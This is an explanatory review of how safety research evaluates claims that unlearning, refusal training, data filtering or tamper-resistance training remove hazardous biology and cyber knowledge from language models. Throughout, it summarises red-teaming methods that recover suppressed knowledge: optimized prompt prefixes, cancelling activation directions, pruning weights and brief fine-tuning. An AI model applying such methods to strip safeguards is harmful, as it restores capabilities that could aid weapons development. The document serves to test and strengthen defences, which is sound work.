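# Reporting norms for safety interventions that claim to remove dangerous capabilities

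## What it means to claim that a dangerous capability was removed

A removal claim is a statement that an intervention has taken a dangerous capability, or a body of dangerous knowledge, out of a large language model or kept the model from acquiring it. A large language model produces text using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the model predicts its training text well. That text comes largely from the web and includes virology papers, writing on computer intrusion and much other material that is useful to honest researchers but could also help someone build a weapon. Models learn some of this knowledge, and developers have tried to remove it or to prevent models from learning it.

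The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer who could show that the relevant knowledge was gone would have less need for those safeguards. But "gone" can mean that the model has the knowledge and refuses to share it, that it has the knowledge in a form ordinary questions no longer reach, or that it never acquired the knowledge. All three can produce the same low score on a test.

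### Four kinds of intervention

The most common safeguard is refusal training. Developers fine-tune a finished model, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples and human ratings that favor declining harmful requests. They often add adversarial training, in which they create jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the refusals) and train the model to resist them. This training changes the weights, but it mainly affects how the model responds. The knowledge stays in the model, which is why a successful jailbreak produces a useful answer.

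Unlearning goes further in its aim. It is additional training of a finished model meant to make it lose chosen knowledge or abilities. The developer needs two bodies of text: a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should stay as good as before. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, described a method of this kind that became a standard point of comparison, best known in its later form, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Their training objective has two parts:

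L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Both parts act on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on its way to an output. The forget term pushes the activations for hazardous passages away from their original values, in a direction meant to represent a novice's lack of knowledge. The retain term penalizes any drift from the original activations on harmless text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. For biology, the forget set consisted of scientific papers used to write test questions, and the retain set was Wikipedia text.

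This objective rewards a change in what the model computes when it reads hazardous text. It doesn't measure whether the information has left the weights. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) cites an analysis that attributes much of the effect of such methods to noise that the treated model adds to its own processing when the context looks harmful. Gradient ascent, another method, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set so that the model gets worse at predicting it, which tends to damage unrelated abilities too. Model editing looks for the internal units that carry a fact and switches them off.

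With data filtering, developers remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never trains on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of key terms to flag suspect documents, then a small classifier to judge the flagged ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training, but the method can't fix an existing model because it requires training a new one from scratch. Filters also make mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues note that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviors.

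Tamper resistance is how hard it is to restore a capability, or to strip a safeguard, by changing a model's weights. Developers usually train for it by simulating an attacker. They perturb the weights or activations to bring out the unwanted behavior, then train the model to behave well despite the perturbation. They hope that an attacker who fine-tunes the resulting model will make slow progress. Such training may accompany unlearning, but it does not necessarily remove any capability.

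### Who holds the weights

How much these differences matter depends on who can access the weights. Users of a hosted model exchange text with the company's servers, so the company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts and fix faults for everyone at once. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then run it without filters and fine-tune its refusals away, and the developer cannot recall copies once they have spread. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, so attacks that change the weights are possible there too, though the company can monitor them.

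A removal claim needs a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to have and be able to do. Li and colleagues considered hosted models, where the company applies unlearning before deployment and the attacker sees the model's outputs and the scores behind them, but not its internals. Someone who downloads the same treated model faces none of those limits, so evidence from the hosted case is a poor guide to what that person could do.

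Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3, 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. He took its score on an index of general capability and counted the days since a closed model first reached that score. The index does not measure knowledge of weapons, but if dangerous capabilities advance at roughly the same rate as general ones, those that only hosted models have today will be available for download in about three months, unless developers of open-weight models find a way to leave them out.

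### The usual instruments: WMDP and MMLU

Most removal claims rest at least partly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and technical consultants wrote it, at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they asked instead about its precursors, its components and closely related knowledge. Specialists then cut anything they considered sensitive.

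Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The evaluator checks only which of the four letters the model rates highest. The version Li and colleagues first described had 4,157 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, lists roughly 3,670 (about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry), so scores from different years may not be based on quite the same questions.

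A low WMDP score alone would prove little, since a model that had lost its general abilities would also score about 25%. Evaluators therefore also report a general test, most often MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. They hope to see a WMDP score near chance and an MMLU score that has barely changed. In one small model, the WMDP biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% while the MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, an MMLU average can hide large losses in individual subjects. The same model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply.

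The WMDP paper reports that models scored about the same on the benchmark's public biology questions as on 122 others judged too sensitive to publish, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions to estimate knowledge of the withheld ones, but it doesn't show how knowledge relates to dangerous capability. A model with a high score may lack the reasoning to put the steps of a weapon together, as the paper notes. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that capabilities can arise from combinations of individually harmless facts, so a model might rebuild what unlearning had removed.

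### Five claims of rising strength

The statement "we removed the capability" can mean any of the following.

1. The treated model scores near chance on a test of the dangerous knowledge.
2. It still does so when evaluators vary the wording and format of the questions and use prompts designed to extract the answers.
3. It withstands fine-tuning up to a stated attack budget, that is, a stated amount of training steps, data, computing or money.
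4. The information is absent from the weights.
5. A person who has the model, together with documents and tools such as web search, cannot obtain the capability.

Each step up needs its own evidence, and for each there is a case where the weaker statement held and the stronger one failed.

RMU illustrates the limits of testing with hostile prompts. Models treated with it score close to chance on WMDP and hold up well against many automated attacks, in which software searches for a prompt that works. But Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information From Language Model Weights?*, cite earlier work in which people extracted the information with prompts they wrote by hand. Evaluators cannot try every jailbreak, so a level 2 claim always covers only the prompts they tried, and its strength depends on how much effort went into those prompts.

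Resistance to prompts does not carry over to changes in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested a defense that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text and also trains the model while an adversary disturbs its activations. This combination tended to do better than scrambling alone against some hostile prompts. But models with filtered training data withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with such defenses added after training. In the earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards of this type within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. Attackers may not need dangerous text, since Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which a small amount of harmless, unrelated data was enough to bring unlearned knowledge back.

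A model can be slow to recover a dangerous capability even if nothing was removed from it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using the models that O'Brien's group had released. They took the unfiltered model, which had seen all the biology text, and rescaled some of its weights in a way that leaves every output unchanged. Then they fine-tuned it on WMDP biology questions. Before the rescaling, the model needed a median of 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the questions used in the attack; afterwards it needed 225. The filtered model, which had never seen the documents that were filtered out, needed 150 in its original form. The experiment used three runs per setting, a budget of 293 updates and one simple training rule. A different attack might rank the models differently, but one case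 is enough to show that slow recovery can come from the arrangement of the weights.

The same paper also shows that absence does not imply resistance. Its example is a model that contains no information about the answers, in a precise mathematical sense, yet learns them in a single training step. The construction is artificial, but it works for an ordinary reason, which is that absence concerns what the weights contain at release, while resistance concerns how fast the model learns from the attacker's data. Level 4 is therefore not simply a stronger version of level 3, and a developer who claims both needs evidence for each.

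Even when a model really lacks dangerous knowledge, a user may still be able to get dangerous help from it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* appeared in tests to lack the knowledge, but they could still use it when it was supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. None of the defenses tested in the paper held against an attacker who combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents. What a person can achieve at level 5 depends on general reasoning ability and the available documents as much as on the weights, so it can't be determined by examining the model alone.

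### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Part of the confusion between these claims comes from the word "unlearning", which had an exact meaning before safety researchers adopted it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced it in 2015 for systems that can forget particular data, and most early work was a response to privacy law. A person asks a company to delete her records, and the company must also remove their influence from a model it has already trained. The ideal result is the model the company would have obtained by training from scratch without those records. Because training involves chance, the definition compares distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution as retraining would, and approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a stated tolerance.

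In "Position: The Term 'Machine Unlearning' Is Overused in LLMs" (June 2026), Yoon, Jun and No argue that "unlearning" should refer only to removing the influence of a specified subset of the training data, so that the model behaves like one retrained without it. The other methods called unlearning, which they sort by goal, suppress particular outputs, obscure the model's internal representations, overwrite one fact with another, or train refusals. On their reading, WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, because nobody has specified a subset of the training data to delete or compared the result with a retrained model. If researchers count every failure to answer as forgetting, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, though it behaves nothing like a model that never saw the data. Nor does a model's failure to reproduce data show that the data's influence is gone. For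 example, a model trained on mathematical solutions taken without permission may stop reproducing them but keep the general skill it gained from them.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, April 2026) assigns the word the other way. It proposes keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behavior, of which the forget set is only a sample, and using "untraining" for the deletion of specified examples. The paper compares this to the difference between training, which fits a finite set of examples, and learning, which generalizes beyond them. The reference model for untraining is one retrained without the forget set, while the reference model for unlearning is one retrained without any example of the concept. Work on dangerous knowledge falls under unlearning in this scheme.

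If a forget set holds a few hundred virology papers and thousands of similar ones remain in the training data, a model that has perfectly unlearned the forget set will still answer questions on virology. The model could pass a common privacy test, which tries to infer whether a given document was in the training data, and still have its dangerous knowledge.

Defenders of the broad safety usage argue from the practical constraints developers face. Barez and colleagues define the goal as a system that no longer exhibits or retains the knowledge or behavior shown in a set of examples, with its other abilities unharmed. Often nobody can tell which training documents produced a capability. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts requests that name a fact or capability but no training subset, if they include an explicit target and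 a reference for judging success. Retraining a frontier model to obtain the ideal comparison is also usually infeasible. Yoon and colleagues reply that the difficulty of meeting an objective doesn't change what the objective is. Researchers without a retrained model should name the substitute they used or say that they were pursuing a different objective.

Defenders of the narrow definition accept that a correctly retrained model may still answer the "forgotten" questions if the same information appears elsewhere in the data. This is the right outcome for a privacy request, but it is a drawback for dangerous capabilities such as weapons knowledge, because a developer could meet the definition perfectly and still release a model that fails even the weakest of the five claims. The concept-level definition avoids this problem, but only where one can say which training examples make up the concept.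 Triantafillou and colleagues exclude more general capabilities from its scope because these may arise from many different kinds of data.

The safety literature still mostly uses "unlearning" broadly, for what a developer is trying to do to a finished model. Yoon and colleagues consider an umbrella term with qualifiers a reasonable compromise if each qualifier is tied to a stated guarantee and to evidence that fits it. Xu and colleagues similarly do not accept a change to the weights alone as proof of success, or a refusal as proof of removal.

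## Test scores of the treated model

The most common evidence for a removal claim is the treated model's test scores, taken without changing its weights. These scores are easy to collect and bear directly on the weakest of the five claims, that the model scores near chance. But researchers have often used them to support stronger claims, and RMU is the best-known case.

### RMU and its original results

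RMU is the revised version of a method that Li and colleagues first released as CUT. It replaces the "novice" direction in the forget term with a random one. Before training begins, the developer draws a random vector u and keeps it fixed. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and RMU works on the activations at one of the early layers. If M(t) stands for the activations there at token t (a word or piece of a word), the two parts of the training objective are averages over tokens:

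L_forget = mean of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖², on hazardous text

L_retain = mean of ‖M_updated(t) − M_original(t)‖², on harmless text

The constant c is large, so minimizing the forget term replaces the usual activations on hazardous text with a strong, meaningless signal that later layers can't use. Training changes the weights of only three layers. Li and colleagues applied the method to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, where they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

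The table gives the reported scores for three open-weight models before and after treatment. The last column, MT-Bench, rates conversation quality, and the other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
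| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU did much better than the three older methods in the same comparison. The best of them on biology brought Zephyr's score down only to 43.8%, and its MT-Bench score collapsed to 1.43. Still, the paper's description of the RMU results as "near random" is a little generous. On roughly 1,270 biology questions, guessing would rarely land more than 2.5 points from 25%, and the treated models scored six to nine points above 25%. An uneven spread of correct answer letters might explain part of the excess, but the models may also have kept some knowledge that ordinary questions could draw out.

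Li and colleagues describe these results differently across the paper. In the abstract, they write that RMU lowers performance on WMDP while maintaining general capabilities, which the table supports. In the introduction, they call the method robust because "unlearned knowledge cannot be recovered by linear probes or adversarial attacks". In the conclusion, they say that it removes information, and they had also publicly announced CUT as a method that "removes hazardous knowledge".

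The evidence for robustness was weaker than the evidence for the scores. Linear probes, small classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance at every layer. The adversarial test used GCG, a program that searches for a string of text that will make a model comply, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. GCG failed on the treated Yi model after 2,500 steps but succeeded on the untreated model in fewer than 50. Li and colleagues described this experiment as qualitative. They also conceded that, with changes to only three layers, "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it from the model", and they excluded later fine-tuning from their threat model. The paper's abstract and conclusion make quite different claims.

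### A low score that misled: "Who's Harry Potter"

Researchers had already faced this problem in a harmless domain. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, to forget the Harry Potter books. They trained it on text that replaced the series' distinctive names and terms with generic expressions. GPT-4 then rated how much the model's continuations of Harry Potter prompts drew on the books, and this score, called Familiarity, fell by 77%. They thought the best check would be for other people to try to extract the knowledge, so they released the model.

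Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took up the invitation in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* and found that the unlearning held up fairly well on Familiarity. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not undo it, but the original model did so poorly in those languages that the test had little power. Jailbreaks raised the score modestly, as did including a few lines or a summary of the books in the prompt.

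When the researchers asked trivia questions with two options, most of the gap between the treated and original models disappeared. On short-answer questions, the treated model did slightly better than the original. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity especially favored this method, because a high score requires the model to produce the terms it had been trained to avoid. Probes also recovered the right answers to easy questions from the treated model's activations as accurately as from the original's.

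None of the 17 earlier papers that Lynch and colleagues surveyed had tested unlearning in other languages or with jailbreaks, and only one had tried fine-tuning the model afterwards. The Harry Potter result is not a fair test of RMU, which works differently and had passed a probe test. But it showed that a model's score can drop sharply on one measure and not at all on another.

### RMU beside refusal training

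In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning is fundamentally different from refusal training. They compared three treated versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public RMU checkpoint. They trained the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable method related to gradient ascent, to move the model away from correct answers on the forget set. They trained the third with direct preference optimization (DPO) to answer questions on the hazardous topics with one of 80 stock refusals.

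They gave themselves full access to the weights and activations, more than RMU's threat model allows, to test whether the knowledge was still there. They count unlearning as failed if any method restores substantial accuracy, either without updating the weights or by updating them with data largely unrelated to the missing knowledge. The table shows WMDP biology scores in percent; the untreated model scored 64.4.

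| Class of test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questioning | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimized text placed before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Cancelling directions in the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

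Under ordinary questioning the three models are nearly indistinguishable, and refusal training, which nobody thinks removes knowledge, has the lowest score. RMU looks best when evaluators try to read answers from inside the model and worst when they cancel the disturbance it introduces. Cancelling directions or deleting weights adds no information to a model, so whatever accuracy came back must have rested on knowledge that the treatment left in place. Fine-tuning can teach, but ten examples from the retain set, which by design has no overlap with the tested knowledge, restored RMU to 61.6%, the refusal-trained model to 57.0% and NPO to 52.7%. (Recovery by training on related facts is a sharper version of this test, which belongs with the retraining evidence.)

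The result for optimized text matters most for users of hosted models, because the final attack consists only of text. Li and colleagues had found GCG ineffective. Łucki and colleagues adapted it to RMU's particular defense and optimized it on six questions, and the resulting prefix raised accuracy across the whole biology test. Li and colleagues' null result therefore reflected their choice of attack. Finding the prefix required access to the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary customer could have found it.

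*Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) explains why RMU could be reversed so completely. It found that the treated model adds a large "junk" vector to its own activations in hazardous contexts, and that blocking a single direction for each domain recovered about 71% of the lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Arditi and Chughtai attributed the remainder to deeper unlearning. But Łucki and colleagues recovered essentially all of the lost score in both domains by allowing a separate direction at each layer, so the first attack may only have missed the remainder.

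A WMDP co-author replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the paper had dealt mainly with hosted models, and wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning. That seems a fair response. RMU met the requirements of its threat model against the attacks its developers tried, and the problem is the broader wording.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning shares the limits of refusal training. Their evidence is strongest for RMU. NPO resisted most of the attacks better, and they saw signs that it removed knowledge more deeply, but it lowered the MMLU score by six points. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples still restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

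### Why the measures disagree

Multiple-choice scoring only compares the four letters, so the model never has to write an answer. Łucki and colleagues used it because it can find knowledge in a model that would refuse the same question in conversation. Some of their prefixes restored most of RMU's multiple-choice accuracy while its written answers remained unreadable, so a test of written answers would have understated the model's knowledge. Other prefixes produced fluent, confident answers that were wrong, and a test that counted any cooperative reply as a success would have overstated it.

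What a probe can find depends on where in the model a treatment acts. The Harry Potter training mainly changed the words the model output, so its internal signals stayed legible. RMU corrupts the signals from an early layer onward, and a probe finds little after that point whether or not the weights still hold the facts. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues show theoretically that this kind of steering also affects the output, lowering the model's confidence in its next token. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that knowledge remains, but little can be inferred about the weights when a probe fails.

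The wording around a question also affects scores. When Łucki and colleagues trained their NPO and refusal models without the template that marks the turns of a conversation, the effect did not carry over to prompts that used it. Nor did the effect of training with the template carry over to prompts without it, so they had to apply the template to half of the training examples. An independent re-test of TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training, also found that scores depended on the prompt template.

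Translating prompts recovered little of the removed knowledge from the Harry Potter model, and translating them into less common languages did not noticeably help against RMU. But both tests used small models with limited ability outside English. Unlearning might still fail in other languages, because fine-tuning in one language doesn't always transfer to others. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) still lists unlearning across languages as an open problem, so reports should state when a score comes from English questions.

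### Benchmarks that reward sorting the questions

The tests described so far involved some effort to extract knowledge. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, instead studied how harmless changes to the questions affect treated models. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they examined, 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions. WMDP and TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, together accounted for 31%.

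When the two sets are separate, a method can succeed by sorting questions into dangerous and harmless ones. To test this, Thaker and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in RMU's forget set. The untreated model generally did slightly better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was obviously wrong. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance. A version with additional adversarial training fell below chance in every category they tested.

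They found a similar weakness in TOFU. When they paired a question about a "forgotten" author with one about a retained author, some treated models refused both and others answered both, whereas a model retrained without the forgotten author would have answered only the second. They also built a filter that searched for the forgotten authors' names but removed no knowledge from the model, and it scored between 99.7% and 100% on the forget questions and 100% on the retain questions.

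The most instructive failure was ECO, which runs a classifier over incoming questions and corrupts those it flags as hazardous. Its reported WMDP results were excellent. But the standard evaluation software puts a line naming the subject before each question, and many MMLU subject names contained the word "college" while no WMDP subject names did. The classifier had been relying on that word to distinguish the two. Without the introductory line, its accuracy dropped to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

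Thaker and colleagues accept that all language-model benchmarks are brittle, but their control, the untreated model, did not fail. Based on the failures they found, they recommend testing several answer formats, holding some questions back from the method's designers, and stating a threat model. Like Yoon and colleagues, they favor the narrow meaning of "unlearning", and they would call suppressing a dangerous topic "censorship" or "alignment".

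### What happens to harmless knowledge

The losses that RMU's MMLU average hides are easiest to see by subject. For Zephyr, the scores changed as follows.

| MMLU subject | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

The treated model answers introductory virology questions no better than chance. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the method "unlearns too much" and suggested that developers could let vetted researchers use the untreated model. But some of the loss may not be damage. Thaker and colleagues note that when retain questions overlap with the forgotten material, successful unlearning should lower scores on some of them. The benchmark doesn't show how large that drop should be, and evaluators can't separate the necessary loss from the excess without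 a comparison model that never saw the hazardous data.

MMLU scores also don't reflect the faults a user would notice first. Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria. It began with sensible advice about washing hands, misspelled "sanitizer", and then produced gibberish. Words such as "viruses" and "pathogens" had the same effect. The disturbance persists once it starts, so a harmless answer that mentions a sensitive term can become incoherent from that point on. The Harry Potter model had comparable side effects, losing Familiarity with English mythology and with the production of the films.

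Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, is also hard to detect from multiple-choice scores. A model could refuse to discuss any biology in conversation and still rank the right letter first. To support a claim that the model is as useful as before, a developer would need to report scores separately for the subjects closest to the removed topic, and measure how often the model refuses or gives garbled replies to harmless written questions that contain sensitive words.

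### What newer methods report

The models used for the RMU results are small and old by current standards, but reporting practice has changed less. *Distinguishable Deletion*, from May 2026, still measures the removal of dangerous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, using the same Zephyr-7B model.

Wizwand's leaderboard *Knowledge Unlearning on WMDP Bio (test)* shows how much scores vary between methods as of January 2026. DUET, a newer method, scores 29.4% on WMDP biology and 60.6% on MMLU, against 31.9% and 57.2% for RMU. The untreated Zephyr on the same list scores only 58.1% on MMLU, so DUET probably started from a different model, and the gap between the two methods is weak evidence of which is better. SimNPO reaches 27.1% on biology but falls to 47.4% on MMLU. Gradient ascent without retain data scores 24.7% on biology and 25.3% on MMLU, so it has destroyed the model's general knowledge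 along with the dangerous part. With retain data, it scores 62.8% on biology and 57.3% on MMLU, so it has removed almost nothing.

A model treated with NPO and retain data scores 63.2% on biology on the leaderboard, but 29.5% in the work of Łucki and colleagues. They converted the hazardous papers into multiple-choice questions before training, which may explain much of the difference because the training then matched the test. Since the same method can produce such different scores, a report has to include the training data and its format.

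Some newer work searches harder for knowledge that remains after unlearning. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) applies automated adversarial prompting to four unlearning methods and counts a leak whenever a query elicits at least one correct reference to the books. It also includes a model that was never pretrained on the series as a baseline. The result is closer to a worst case than an average over fixed questions would be, but it covers only the prompts that the search finds.

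The published scores for Zephyr-7B treated with RMU support a claim of about this strength: "On the standard English multiple-choice questions, with no further changes to its weights, the treated model answered 31.2% of WMDP biology questions and 28.2% of WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, its average score fell by one point, its computer security score fell by 20 points, and its virology score fell to chance."

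## Retraining tests for knowledge that was hidden and not removed

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU-treated model on a handful of examples and restored most of the score it had lost. The knowledge may have stayed in the weights, or the examples may have taught it again, and a test of removal has to distinguish between the two.

Earlier studies counted the training steps a model needed to regain lost knowledge and took fast relearning as a sign that the knowledge had never been removed. Deeb and Roger point out that this count has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps would indicate hidden knowledge and how many would indicate new learning. Comparison with an untrained model doesn't reliably distinguish the two either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned an artificial grammar, stopped using some of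 its rules after fine-tuning, and was then trained on the full grammar again. At the lowest level of the grammar, this network took longer to relearn those rules than a randomly initialized network took to learn them, because training first had to undo the suppression.

### Splitting the facts in two

Deeb and Roger replaced the step count with a controlled experiment. It needs a set of independent facts that the model knows, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. For instance, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help with guessing when Pac-Man came out. The experiment has four steps.

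1. Divide the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
3. Retrain the treated model on T alone.
4. Test it on V.

The retraining data contain no answers to the questions in V, so if the model can answer them again, the answers must have come from its own weights. Retraining on T can bring back the answers to V because the unlearning method suppressed both groups together, and undoing the suppression for one tends to undo it for the other.

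Deeb and Roger built four datasets for this purpose.

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Academic questions, regrouped into ten subject areas with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, after strict removal of overlapping ones | Pretraining |
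| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning just before the experiment |

Each dataset had five splits of 157 facts. Four splits (628 facts) served as T and the fifth as V. The main model was Meta's Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set), and training the model on wrong answers. They applied the unlearning to plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so success did not depend on repeating the same format. For the retraining, they tried six learning rates, kept the best result, and averaged over two choices of V. They estimated the resulting uncertainty at no more than about 5.5 percentage points.

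The main results include only settings that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5% of its original value. In these settings, RMU and gradient difference substantially lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining on T, the treated models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on V for all three methods, on all three datasets of pretraining knowledge.

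The methods still failed with a looser limit. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still restored much of the forgotten material. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released.

To check that the test detects hidden knowledge, they built a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the target birthdays but stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on T raised the target accuracy to 83%. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar pattern on another dataset, where treated models answered none of the forgotten questions correctly. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set, the most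 affected model answered more than 60% of the remaining questions correctly.

### Calculating the recovery rate

The figure of 88% is a recovery rate, which Deeb and Roger define as follows:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the treated model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model scores 70% after retraining and the treated model scores 62%. The recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. But a treated model that recovered nothing and guessed every answer would score 25%, and its recovery rate would be 25/70, or 36%. Subtracting the guessing level from both scores gives a figure that starts at zero:

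(62 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 37/45 = 82%

Deeb and Roger do not make this correction, but it would change their main finding only a little. If the original model scored 60%, the correction would lower a recovery rate of 88% to 79%, so most of the knowledge would still have been hidden rather than removed. The correction matters much more for low recovery rates, because a rate of 35% may come almost entirely from lucky guesses.

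Their abstract describes the result as 88% of "the pre-unlearning accuracy", but the formula divides by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The formula is better because practice on multiple-choice questions can raise a model's score even if nothing was hidden. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on WMDP biology questions. One model scored 69.0% after gradient ascent and retraining, while the original model, with no unlearning or retraining, scored 64.0%. Dividing 69.0 by 64.0 would give a recovery of 108%.

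Other papers define "recovery" differently. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts the accuracy before retraining from the accuracy after it. If the treated model in the invented example had scored 27% before retraining, its recovery by this definition would be 35 percentage points. As Xiao and colleagues note, such differences are hard to compare when methods start from different accuracies.

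### Facts that the model learned in fine-tuning

Unlike the other datasets, the random birthdays had a recovery rate below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, though the rate for RMU was high again. Guessing alone would produce about 25% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, so these two methods left little knowledge to recover. Both methods had failed on everything the model learned in pretraining.

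Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts and then remove them, will make unlearning look more robust than it is. Dangerous knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, so success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove it. But Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and they leave open how general the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge is.

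An earlier version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion because the facts in its birthday dataset were not quite independent. Some names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the recovery largely disappeared for two of the three methods.

### How much damage to allow

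Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that the 5% allowance itself explains why so much knowledge came back. In their account, most unlearning methods make the model fail on dangerous facts by damaging general concepts that both dangerous and harmless facts depend on. Retraining on other facts repairs these concepts, and the dangerous facts become usable again.

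Sondej and Yang's evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack could generally undo what the unlearning achieved after the model's loss (its prediction error) on harmless text had risen by 0.1%, but not what it had achieved before. The comparison with Deeb and Roger is less direct than Sondej and Yang suggest, because Sondej and Yang describe the 5% as a limit on loss, whereas Deeb and Roger set it on accuracy. Still, more selective methods did better on the same test, as Sondej and Yang's explanation predicts.

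CIR, their own method, filters out the internal signals that many texts share before changing the weights. Xiao and colleagues combined it with MCU, which steers the changes away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP biology questions, in percent. "MLP Breaking" is the basic method to which they added CIR and MCU.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T | MMLU |
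|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0 | not reported | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

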